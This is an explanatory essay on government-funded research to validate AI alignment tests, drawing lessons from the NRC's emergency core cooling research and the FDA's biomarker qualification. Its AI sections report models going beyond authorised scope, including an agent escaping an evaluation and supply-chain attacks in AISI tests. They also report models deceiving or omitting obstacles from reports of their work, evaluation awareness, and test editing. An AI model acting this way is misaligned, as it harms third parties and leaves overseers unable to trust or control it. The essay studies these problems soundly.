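# Regulator-funded research to make evidence about AI alignment reliable

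## What is regulatory science, and why does AI alignment evidence need it?

Regulatory science is research that develops the tests, models and standards regulators use to judge products. For example, a medicines agency needs to know which blood measurements give early warning of liver damage, and a nuclear agency needs a computer model that predicts how hot reactor fuel gets when a cooling pipe breaks. Answering these questions takes new research, and companies with products to sell have an interest in the results, so governments have often funded the work themselves.

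The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, pays universities to do some of its regulatory science. The FDA's *Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)* lists five university centers, the oldest at the University of Maryland (2012). The current awards began in September 2023 and are capped at $50 million over five years. Universities compete for the money, but most of it goes to research needs the FDA has identified. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has paid for experiments and computer codes that it then used to judge reactors.

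Whether governments should do the same for advanced AI depends on what the research would be for. "Safety research" and "testing" can refer to several different kinds of work, so a government can easily fund the wrong kind.

### Three kinds of spending

A government can test whether a new car protects its driver in a head-on collision by buying the car, putting a dummy in the driver's seat, running the car into a barrier and reading the sensors in the dummy's head and chest. This is a product test, which measures the safety of one model of car.

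Confirmatory research independently checks the manufacturer's own evidence. If the manufacturer submits a computer simulation of a crash, government engineers can rebuild the simulation with their own software, vary the assumptions, or crash a real car at the angle where the simulated result looks too good. These checks catch honest mistakes as well as choices that make the car look safer than it is.

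Methods research creates or validates the test itself, before any particular car is tested. Researchers have to find out how far a human chest can compress before the ribs break, and build a dummy whose chest gives way at about the same load. They have to pick a speed and an angle that resemble those of fatal crashes. Then they have to check against accident records that drivers of high-scoring cars are hurt less. Without that last step, they know only that a passing car kept the sensor readings below a set limit, not whether it protects people on the road. If the dummy's neck is too stiff, a car that would break a real neck can pass, and every manufacturer that designs for good scores will design cars to protect the stiff neck instead of a real one.

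So a government can spend heavily on product tests and still have no reliable test. A manufacturer has a reason to pay for tests of its own car, because it wants to sell it. But a better crash-test dummy helps its rivals just as much, so no manufacturer has much reason to fund one alone, and one that does may gain influence over what the dummy measures.

### Alignment and how people test for it

The products here are frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and would be subject to any regulation of them. A training run is the large computation that produces a new model.

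*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the private funder Schmidt Sciences, defines technical alignment as ensuring that a system's behavior matches its intended specification. A developer can fail to achieve this in two ways. The first is misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests. The second is underspecification, where many patterns of behavior satisfy the objective during training, and the model may acquire one that departs from the intended pattern in new circumstances. Underspecification is the worse problem for a regulator because the intended and faulty patterns can look identical until circumstances change.

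A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a computer when an evaluator instructs it to. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity, such as whether the same model uses somebody's password that it comes across during an ordinary programming job. One success is enough to establish a capability, but a propensity is a rate that depends on which situations the evaluator chose to stage.

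Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behavior. It could help a regulator find a bad tendency that no staged situation triggered. It is still unclear whether interpretability can do this reliably enough to support an official decision.

Several governments have set up national safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most have no licensing power. AISI, for example, can test a model before its release and publish its findings, but cannot forbid the release.

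### The evidence an approving body would lack

A regulator with the power to approve frontier models would want to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do across millions of uses that nobody supervises closely. The second matters because a very capable model that stays within its instructions poses a different risk from one that does not. Deciding whether to approve a training run would be even harder, because the model would not exist yet. The evidence would have to come from earlier models or from partly trained versions of the new one.

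Developers and institutes have methods for gathering evidence about propensities, but nobody has validated those methods for a decision of this kind the way crash researchers validate a dummy. Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations with three properties. Construct validity means that a test measures the trait it is supposed to, as a good dummy's chest behaves like a human chest. Predictive validity means that scores predict behavior in real use, as crash scores should predict injuries. Robustness means that scores stay informative once developers optimize for them, a property the stiff-necked dummy lacks. The funder also considers it an open question what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector for AI models in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), and what finding would show that the detector is not good enough.

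A funder inviting proposals has reason to emphasize what is unknown, so its list of questions is only weak evidence of how bad things are. A 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, cited in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), provides stronger evidence. It found that many benchmarks designed to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. A developer could raise its safety score on such a benchmark simply by making the model more capable.

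Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Two tests of the same pair of OpenAI models show the practical consequences of the lack of validation. OpenAI built the first after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so in 0%.

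AISI put Astra through its own simulated cybersecurity scenarios before the release and got the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set. In some runs Astra carried on after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

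Both results may be correct. The scenarios differed, AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behavior. But an official given both results would have to decide whether Astra was the safer or the more dangerous of the two models, with no validated way to tell which test better predicts how they behave when customers use them.

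### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of the results of its own alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company announced the decision on September 28 and had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

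The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is plausible because people put some of those obstacles there deliberately.

The decision delayed a flagship product, so it is fair evidence that alignment tests can change what a company does. But it does little to show that the tests are sound, because OpenAI devised them, ran them and set the standard that the model missed. If the model had passed, the public would have had to take OpenAI's word for it, based on those same tests.

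Outside organizations help test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI decides what to do with the findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the earlier model, has sections on alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. It also covers the company's own tests of whether the model respects warnings, avoids a planted shortcut and responds honestly when a search tool is broken.

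The difficulty became plainer on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. According to the card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

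OpenAI had therefore found two successive models worse than an earlier one at telling users accurately what work they had done. It shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2. The later model may have declined much less, and both decisions may have been right. To check, an outsider would need both models' scores on a common test and evidence of how serious a problem in use a given drop in score indicates. OpenAI could supply the scores now, but producing that evidence would take research on test methods.

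thezvi reads the flat scores on the other evaluations as lost ground, on the view that evaluations become more misleading over time. That is a conjecture, and the tests now in use cannot easily refute it, because their own reliability is the point in dispute.

### Who could pay

A regulator need not wait for this research to be finished. Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have long used calls for more evidence to delay it, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. They propose making the gathering of evidence the first objective of regulation, since rules that require disclosure and study can come before rules about what is safe. They also quote an opposing view from a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The two groups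 disagree much more about what governments should do in the meantime than about whether somebody should produce the evidence. That leaves the question of who should pay for it, and there are four main candidates.

The regulator is the obvious funder for this research because it knows which decision a test has to inform and can write the finished test into its rules. The NRC and the FDA both worked this way, with mixed results. An agency that has paid for a method over many years may be slow to see the method's faults. Most countries also don't yet have a regulator with authority to approve frontier models.

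Developers have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, and they already pay for a good deal of alignment testing. They also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the product but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Developers can fund research without controlling it, though. A legislature can require regulated companies to pay a user fee towards the regulator's costs and let the regulator choose the research.

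A separate science agency could be a national safety institute or a research council. Because it doesn't grant licenses, it has no past approvals to defend and is freer to publish results that embarrass both the regulator and the developer. But it is also further from regulatory decisions, so it may produce good science that doesn't answer any question a regulator faces. Private philanthropy has a similar weakness. Schmidt Sciences funds work on the right problems, but its agenda covers only 2026, and no government can direct what it funds next.

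The remaining candidate is an international fund that several governments would pay into. Sharing the cost makes sense because a sound test is as useful in one country as in another, and a shared test would spare developers several incompatible ones. But no international body has the power to license frontier models or training runs. The fund would have to develop tests for national authorities to adopt one by one, or for an international licensing body that governments have yet to create.

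## How did nuclear regulators build the methods they regulate by?

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. In the water-cooled reactors that American utilities run, the fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, whose walls are called cladding. Water flowing between the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the decay heat is enough to melt the core. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has about a minute to flood the core with fresh water.

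Nobody can test that system by breaking the main pipe of a working power station. Regulators have to judge it by calculation, and for years they had few experiments to check their calculations against. The US government eventually paid for such experiments and used the results to rewrite its rule. The work began badly because the agency in charge of it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

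### An agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made US nuclear weapons, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that a single agency could not combine these functions and that the AEC put its military and promotional duties first. Both were staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator.

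The conflict began to matter in the 1960s. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, but the industry had only operated units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

Larger cores also gave off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not proportionally enlarged the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. The AEC had treated that building as a last barrier that would hold no matter what happened inside. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported that a molten core could break through it if emergency cooling failed. From then on, the public's protection depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which hardly anyone had tested.

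Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to build the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho, a small working reactor in which researchers could stage the accident. LOFT fell years behind because of weak management, a design change and budget cuts. The regulatory staff complained, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews reactor safety. The AEC nevertheless moved money from LOFT and other research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, an experimental reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. One official, Milton Shaw, ran both the breeder program and the safety research. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the AEC's critics, Robert Gillette of *Science* magazine found that between 1965 and 1968 the agency diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress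 had voted for safety research.

### The semiscale tests

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran preliminary experiments, which they called "semiscale" tests, to help design LOFT. They heated a simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

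The apparatus was a poor copy of a reactor. Its core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power station, and its coolant channels had a different layout. A small vessel has far more hot metal wall for each gallon of water than a large one, so it makes more steam, and the steam and water have to push past each other in a much narrower gap. NRC staff later attributed the result to the extremely small size of the tests and the timing of the injection, in a draft paper circulated with Minners's *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (1985), an internal memo by an NRC branch chief.

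The tests therefore could not show that emergency cooling would fail in a full-size reactor, but they did show that the computer programs used to predict its behavior had got a simple case badly wrong. Engineers had designed the real systems almost entirely on the basis of such programs, so officials in 1971 had lost a reason to believe that emergency cooling worked.

The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was courting President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. It tried to keep the results quiet, and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it published "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling. Accounts differ on how strict these were. Walker and Wellock write that some utilities would have had to lower their reactors' peak temperatures,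 and therefore their power. According to the critics, every reactor then running or awaiting a license could meet the criteria.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings. The hearings opened in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Much of the damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts. J. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety for the contractor that ran the Idaho tests, testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication. He said the office had made the laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the semiscale results meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as a way of keeping reports factual. At Oak Ridge National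 Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers had found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the interim criteria allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments the same month it published the criteria.

Two of the AEC's own reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before publication that the computer programs were too immature to use for licensing reactors. Colmar testified that he noticed weaknesses in emergency cooling in February 1970, months before the semiscale tests, while correcting the manufacturer Westinghouse's misreading of its own program. Confirmatory research was useful here because an engineer who could rework the applicant's analysis found a mistake that the applicant had missed. But he could not supply the missing experiments, and his superiors went ahead without them.

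### Appendix K

The AEC issued its final rule in January 1974. One part, section 50.46 of the federal code, set limits on what may happen to the core after a pipe breaks. The most important is that the cladding must never get hotter than 2,200°F. Zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam when it is very hot. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen, and leaves the cladding so brittle that it may shatter when cold water reaches it. For the same reason, the rule limited oxidation of the cladding to 17%.

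The other part, Appendix K, specified how companies had to calculate whether a reactor would stay within the limits. It is a set of conservative margins, which are deliberately pessimistic assumptions that a regulator imposes because the evidence is too weak for a realistic estimate. Companies had to use a high figure for decay heat and allow for swollen fuel rods blocking the path of the water. They could not count the cooling from water briefly rewetting a rod after it first heats up. For several other processes, such as the flow of coolant out of the break, Appendix K prescribed the formula.

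If a utility followed these instructions and calculated a peak of 2,300°F, it would have to lower the power in the hottest part of the core until the calculated peak dropped below 2,200°F, even if its engineers were sure that the true figure was far lower. This protects the public against what the experts don't know, but the utility and its customers lose electricity. The tradeoff is sensible when a regulator has to decide before the science is ready, but nobody can say how large the total margin is. A dozen pessimistic assumptions may combine to describe an accident that could never happen, or one optimistic formula may go unnoticed among them. Experiments later showed that Appendix K had both faults.

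### A research office for the regulator

The hearings helped lead Congress to abolish the AEC. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved the agency's development work and laboratories to a new energy research agency and its licensing work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

Under the original bill, the new regulator would have had to use the energy agency's staff or outside contractors for its safety research, much as the AEC's regulators had done. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would leave the separation incomplete. In its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the committee proposed a research office inside the regulator, with its own staff. It wrote that federal nuclear regulators would, for the first time, have a research capability independent of the policies that promoted the industry. It expected most of the staff to come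 from an AEC office that had only 54 safety research personnel, who managed contracts and did no experiments themselves.

The Act as passed created the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research to recommend, conduct and contract for research that the NRC "deems necessary for the performance of its licensing and related regulatory functions". *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization*, a 2014 paper by West, Thomas and Iyengar, who all worked in the office, describes how the office does this.

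Most projects at the NRC's research office start with a request from the staff who license and inspect reactors. These staff can ask for informal help or file a formal request with an agreed scope, schedule and budget. The office calls these shorter projects confirmatory research, and they provide the licensing staff with experiments or computer models. The office also does forward-looking research on decisions the NRC expects to face within a few years, such as whether a plant can safely run for more than 60 years, and some long-term work on questions five or more years away. It justifies this work on the grounds that industry doesn't always study a safety problem before it becomes pressing.

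A dispute about clogged drains shows how the NRC and the industry divided the research. After a pipe break, a reactor's pumps have to draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and recirculate it. If chemicals in the water react with debris, the products may block the strainers. The NRC ran small studies to see whether the danger was real. It then ran joint experiments with the industry to define the problem, and later a larger program of its own. That program raised further questions, which the NRC told the companies to answer at their own expense.

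The office does some of its work in-house and pays national laboratories and commercial contractors for the rest. Both its own researchers and the staff who requested the work review the results, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards usually also reviews major projects. The office shares data and some costs with the industry's research institute, but the NRC interprets the data itself.

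This arrangement has two limitations. First, the NRC controls the research questions, but the laboratories it often relies on to answer them belong to the Department of Energy, which develops and promotes nuclear technology. Second, the office needs the consent of the commissioners or the licensing staff to start research. This keeps the work relevant to decisions, but research that would embarrass the licensing staff needs the commissioners' support. The NRC's budget also comes largely from fees on the companies it licenses, which raises separate questions about its independence.

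### What the experiments found

Between the AEC's 1974 rule and 1985, the NRC spent more than $700 million on emergency cooling research. In the draft paper that Minners reviewed, staff estimated that the Department of Energy and its predecessors, American industry and foreign researchers had together spent about the same amount, bringing the total to over $1.5 billion.

The money paid for experiments of increasing size. University researchers studied single phenomena, such as the flow of mist past a hot surface, in small rigs where they could take hundreds of measurements. Engineers then checked the resulting formulas in larger "separate effects" facilities, each of which reproduced one stage of the accident. Finally, "integral" facilities reproduced the whole accident, from the pipe break to the reflooding of the core. LOFT was the most realistic of the NRC's integral facilities because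 it was an actual reactor running at commercial temperatures and pressures, though it was only about a fifth of the size of the plants it represented. Its tests included three large pipe breaks, two of intermediate size and nine small ones. Semiscale also stayed in operation, and the program came to rely on it heavily. Researchers could run it cheaply and often, and compare its results with LOFT's to learn how much size mattered.

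At every stage, researchers compared the measurements with predictions from new computer programs that the NRC had paid for. This gave the regulator its own tools for predicting an accident and a record of how wrong they tended to be.

The main finding was that Appendix K was very pessimistic. Temperatures in LOFT were more than 600°F lower than the Appendix K method predicted for the same accidents. One reason was that water rewetted the rods after they first heated up, which Appendix K forbade companies to assume. The required figure for decay heat was also more than 20% too high early in the accident, and real fuel rods cooled better than the electric heaters used in place of them in most experiments.

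Tests at the FLECHT facility found that swollen fuel rods mattered less than people had feared, because the blockages did not impair cooling while water was refilling the core. So on two of the issues that had most embarrassed the AEC, the semiscale result and the swelling at Oak Ridge, later evidence favored the agency's belief that its reactors had ample safety margins. But in 1971 the AEC had no good grounds for that belief, and it had stopped funding some of the research that could have provided them. General Electric's internal Reed Report of 1975 criticized poor understanding and small safety margins. The NRC later accepted that many of the report's conclusions had been valid when it was written.

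Not every error was on the safe side. The staff reported that some of the required models were inadequate, including the one for coolant rushing out of the break, and that one of the required models was nonconservative, meaning that it made the accident look milder than it would be. Their summary did not name the nonconservative model. It was most likely the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly steam and droplets cool a hot rod, which the NRC removed from Appendix K in 1988 because it overstated the cooling under some conditions. The rule was designed to be pessimistic throughout, but it had contained an optimistic formula for 14 years, and only experiments could have exposed the error.

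### The 1988 rule

The NRC changed the rule in September 1988. In its notice in the Federal Register (1988), it let companies choose between the old Appendix K method and a realistic calculation with a stated uncertainty. The limits themselves stayed where they were, at 2,200°F and 17% oxidation. The practical instructions followed eight months later, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). A company that chooses the realistic method works through these steps:

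1. It builds a computer model of its reactor that tries to predict what would really happen. Where experiments exist, the model should match their average result, and the company should not add pessimism to be safe.
2. It runs the model for a range of accidents, from a complete break of the largest pipe down to breaks small enough to matter less, and finds the worst.
3. It estimates how far the answer could be off. Part of this uncertainty comes from errors in the program, which the company measures by comparing predictions with experiments of different sizes. The rest comes from such things as the condition of the fuel, the power level when the pipe breaks, and the jump from a small test rig to a full-size plant.
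4. It combines these into a temperature that the cladding has a 95% probability of staying below.
5. It compares that temperature with 2,200°F.

In the simplest case the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If T is the best estimate of the peak temperature and σ is the standard deviation of the error, the company has to show that

T + 2σ ≤ 2,200°F.

On a bell curve, 95% of the values lie below T + 1.645σ. The NRC accepted 2σ as a cautious substitute for 1.645σ, and the difference allows for doubt about whether the values really follow a bell curve.

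Some invented numbers show why this changed the incentives. If T is 1,700°F and σ is 150°F, the figure to compare is 2,000°F and the reactor passes. If σ is 300°F, the figure is 2,300°F and the same reactor fails, with the same best estimate. A company can therefore get permission to run at higher power by reducing its uncertainty, which means doing or paying for better research. Under Appendix K, a better experiment often didn't help a company get that permission, because the prescribed assumptions stayed the same whatever the experiment found.

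### How far the research succeeded

Judged as science, the program did what a regulator would want. It replaced a guess about the size of the safety margin with measurements, and it caught at least one error on the dangerous side. The NRC could also then check companies' work with its own computer programs. In the Federal Register notice, it cited twenty years of experience and called independent analysis with independent methods the most effective way to review a company's new methods. The agency's interest in defending its budget may have influenced that view, but Colmar's discovery at Westinghouse also supports it.

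But the practical effect was mostly to relax a rule. In the 1985 draft, staff expected lifting the restrictions to allow extra electricity worth several hundred million dollars a year. If they were right, the savings would have repaid the $1.5 billion within a decade. Minners doubted parts of this analysis and called the assumed 5% rise in power unsupported, though he thought even a small rise would be worthwhile. Bob Colmar, apparently the same engineer who had objected in 1971, asked whether the NRC should be doing this at all. He argued that companies could propose the change themselves if they stood to save money, and that the NRC should stick to changes that improved safety. Minners replied that the savings would go to electricity customers, who had only the government to speak for them, and that the NRC had some responsibility because it had knowingly imposed an overly conservative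 rule.

Minners has the better argument. If a regulator accepts evidence only when it supports stricter rules, nobody will bring it evidence. The safety gain is harder to establish. NRC staff suggested that utilities could use their new freedom to reduce radiation damage to the steel reactor vessel, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the safety advantages were substantial. But the NRC also wrote in the final notice that a large pipe break is so unlikely that the choice between the two methods has little effect on the risk to the public.

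In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Walker and Wellock note that regulators and industry had assumed a large pipe break was the most likely cause of such an accident, and had given little attention to small failures that operators make worse. After 1979, the NRC funded research on small breaks and operator behavior. Research can answer the questions covered by a rule extremely well while the greater danger lies in one the rule leaves out.

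The weakest part of the new method was its treatment of uncertainty, which replaced the old margins. Minners generally supported the revision, but he called this part of the 1985 draft "a fatal flaw". The draft required companies to account for uncertainty without specifying how much caution the NRC would require, so the staff would have had to improvise in every case. The NRC later met much of this objection by accepting the 95% level, but it chose that level mainly because engineers already used it in similar calculations, rather than deriving it from a target for public safety.

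The NRC conceded in the Federal Register notice that its uncertainty method was still "new and untried", apart from General Electric's use of an uncertainty evaluation with one of its own programs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards backed the new rule in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46* (1988). But it pointed out that the NRC had demonstrated its method only for the first temperature peak, when the coolant rushes out. The later peak, when water refills the core, would be harder. Harold Lewis, a member of the committee, added that he thought the NRC's staff were confusing uncertainty with a probability distribution and misusing the term "confidence limits", and that they would go on doing so until some professional statisticians joined the work. His complaint mattered because the size of the uncertainty now determined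 the size of the safety margin.

Some of the NRC's outside reviewers questioned whether anyone could complete the demonstration. Commissioner James Asselstine had asked for public comment on whether an independent body such as the American Physical Society should check the technical basis, but the NRC decided that it had been reviewed enough. The NRC also went ahead before an international project had finished its full-scale tests of whether emergency water would bypass the core. The one test finished by then had shown more margin than researchers had expected from the small rigs.

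The NRC was more careless with the Dougall-Rohsenow formula. It took the formula off the list for new calculations but let companies keep it in models it had already approved, reasoning that those models were still very pessimistic overall. If a company later revised its model in a way that cut the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, it could no longer use the formula where the formula overstated the cooling. This policy was defensible and spared companies a good deal of work, but it relied on one known error to cancel another, a practice the research was supposed to end.

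The AEC planned LOFT in the early 1960s, but the NRC didn't finish rewriting the rule until 1988. The experiments account for only part of the delay. The NRC announced in December 1978 that it intended to revise the rule, but the Three Mile Island accident then occupied its staff, and work on the revision stopped until July 1981. Many commenters said they would not support a change that required another lengthy hearing. In 1983 the NRC adopted a stopgap that let companies use more realistic models within the old requirements, so some of the research was used in licensing decisions five years before the rule changed.

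The delay did less harm than it might have, because reactors changed little. American utilities ordered no new plants after 1978, so results from a 1985 experiment still applied to the reactors in service. The same physical laws also govern pipes and steam in a test rig and in a power station, although the difference in scale causes difficulties. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, so a research program that took 14 years to revise a test would be studying models that nobody used any more.

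The AEC paid for a second method, which led to a stricter rule. In 1972 it commissioned the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) to estimate how likely a severe accident was. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, led the work with help from AEC staff. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, so that analysts can estimate its probability from the probabilities of those failures. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Many people praised the study as pioneering, but others objected that it had missed many paths to an accident and that its data did not support the comparisons in its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that summary. But it kept the general approach,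 and its research office still maintains risk models of individual plants. In an analysis filed with Minners's memo, NRC staff used probability estimates alongside conventional engineering and found that a plant's loss of all alternating-current power could contribute significantly to the overall risk. The NRC proposed that every plant be able to keep its core cool through such a blackout for a set period, which its existing rules had not explicitly required.

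## What did the FDA's research programs achieve, and where did they fall short?

The NRC spent more than $700 million studying one kind of accident in one kind of nuclear reactor. The FDA regulates thousands of very different products and has had far less money for research, so it leaves most of the testing to the companies that make them. A drug company pays for the laboratory work, animal studies and human trials of its drug, and FDA staff review the results.

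*Prescription for Progress* (Goldberg and Pitts, 2006), a paper for the Manhattan Institute think tank, cites an estimate that companies spend an average of $800 million to $1.7 billion to bring one product to market. It also reports that President Bush's 2007 budget proposed $5.9 million for the Critical Path Initiative, the FDA's main program for improving test methods. That is less than 1% of the low end of that range, although the FDA also did research outside the initiative.

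Drug companies have little reason to fund test methods that their rivals could use. The FDA has explained that a company that develops a new measurement usually gathers only enough data to justify using it for one drug, and rarely makes the measurement public. As a result, nobody learns whether it would work for other drugs. Goldberg and Pitts noted that in 2006 there was still no reliable way to predict liver damage, even though this was a common reason drugs failed.

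### The Critical Path Initiative

The FDA launched the Critical Path Initiative in March 2004 with a report called *Innovation/Stagnation*. Companies were submitting fewer innovative products for approval despite great advances in biology, and the agency concluded that the methods for testing products needed modernizing. In March 2006 it published a list of 76 opportunities for using new science, such as genetics and medical imaging, to predict more accurately whether a product would be safe and effective.

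Congress first funded the initiative directly in 2008, four years after it began. FDA's *Projects Receiving Critical Path Support in Fiscal Year 2008* (2009) describes more than 50 projects that received some of the money. One was the Sentinel System, which was meant to let the FDA look for harm from products already on sale without waiting for someone to report it. The agency would send questions to organizations that hold health records, which would search their own data and return a summary. In another, the FDA and Duke University founded a partnership to find better ways to run clinical trials.

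By then the initiative also covered food and veterinary products. Three of the first four projects on the 2008 list were mainly computer systems: a new portal for reports of side effects, a replacement for paper files, and Sentinel. They could make the FDA better at its job, but they gave its reviewers no new tests for judging a drug before approval.

### How the FDA qualifies a test

Qualification is the FDA's formal acceptance of a test for a stated context of use, meaning a specific decision and the conditions under which the test may inform it. Many of these tests measure biomarkers, which are signs of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The FDA also qualifies animal models and questionnaires about how patients feel. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces the FDA's biomarker program to 2007. Congress set out the current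 procedure in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

Suppose several companies believe that a protein in urine rises before the usual blood tests show kidney damage. They would go through these steps:

1. They send the FDA a letter of intent, which names the protein and proposes a context of use, such as detecting early kidney damage in short trials on healthy volunteers. The FDA aims to reply within three months.
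2. If the FDA accepts the letter, they write a qualification plan. This sets out how they will study the protein and what evidence would show that it works. The FDA aims to review the plan within six months.
3. They carry out the plan and submit all their evidence. The FDA aims to decide within ten months.
4. If the FDA qualifies the protein, any company can use it for the stated purpose. As FDA's *Drug Development Tools (DDT) Qualification Programs* explains, the company doesn't have to ask the agency to reconsider whether the protein is suitable.

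Limiting each qualification to a context of use keeps the FDA from accepting more than the evidence supports. A protein that indicates kidney damage in healthy volunteers may be useless in patients whose kidneys are already failing, and a qualification for use in healthy volunteers would not cover those patients. According to the FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*, the agency qualifies the biomarker, not the method of measuring it, so a poor laboratory kit could still give a misleading result for a qualified protein.

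Qualification is voluntary. A company can instead persuade reviewers to accept a biomarker as part of its own drug application, and Collins and colleagues write that this is the more common route. Once reviewers accept the biomarker, the company has no reason to show that it works for anyone else.

### Few tests have qualified

Collins and colleagues found that by July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 biomarker projects into the program and qualified eight biomarkers. The most recent qualification was in 2018, and all eight had gone through the procedure that existed before the 2016 law. Thirty of the 61 projects had not got past the letter of intent.

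The pace has picked up a little since then. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* reports that the FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025. By January 1, 2026, the agency had qualified 20 tools, 11 of them biomarkers, and 151 projects were in development (FDA, 2026). *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026), a trade-press summary of the agency's next update, reports 22 qualified tools and 160 projects at the end of July. A newer track for unconventional methods had 27 projects, but the FDA had not yet qualified anything through it.

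Collins and colleagues could not calculate how long the full qualification process takes, because the FDA's database gives only the final date for biomarkers that qualified, but they could time some of the steps. The FDA took a median of six months to review a letter of intent and 14 months to review a plan, about twice its targets or more. Letter reviews slowed after the agency published those targets in 2020, taking a median of 13.4 months for the 12 letters submitted since then.

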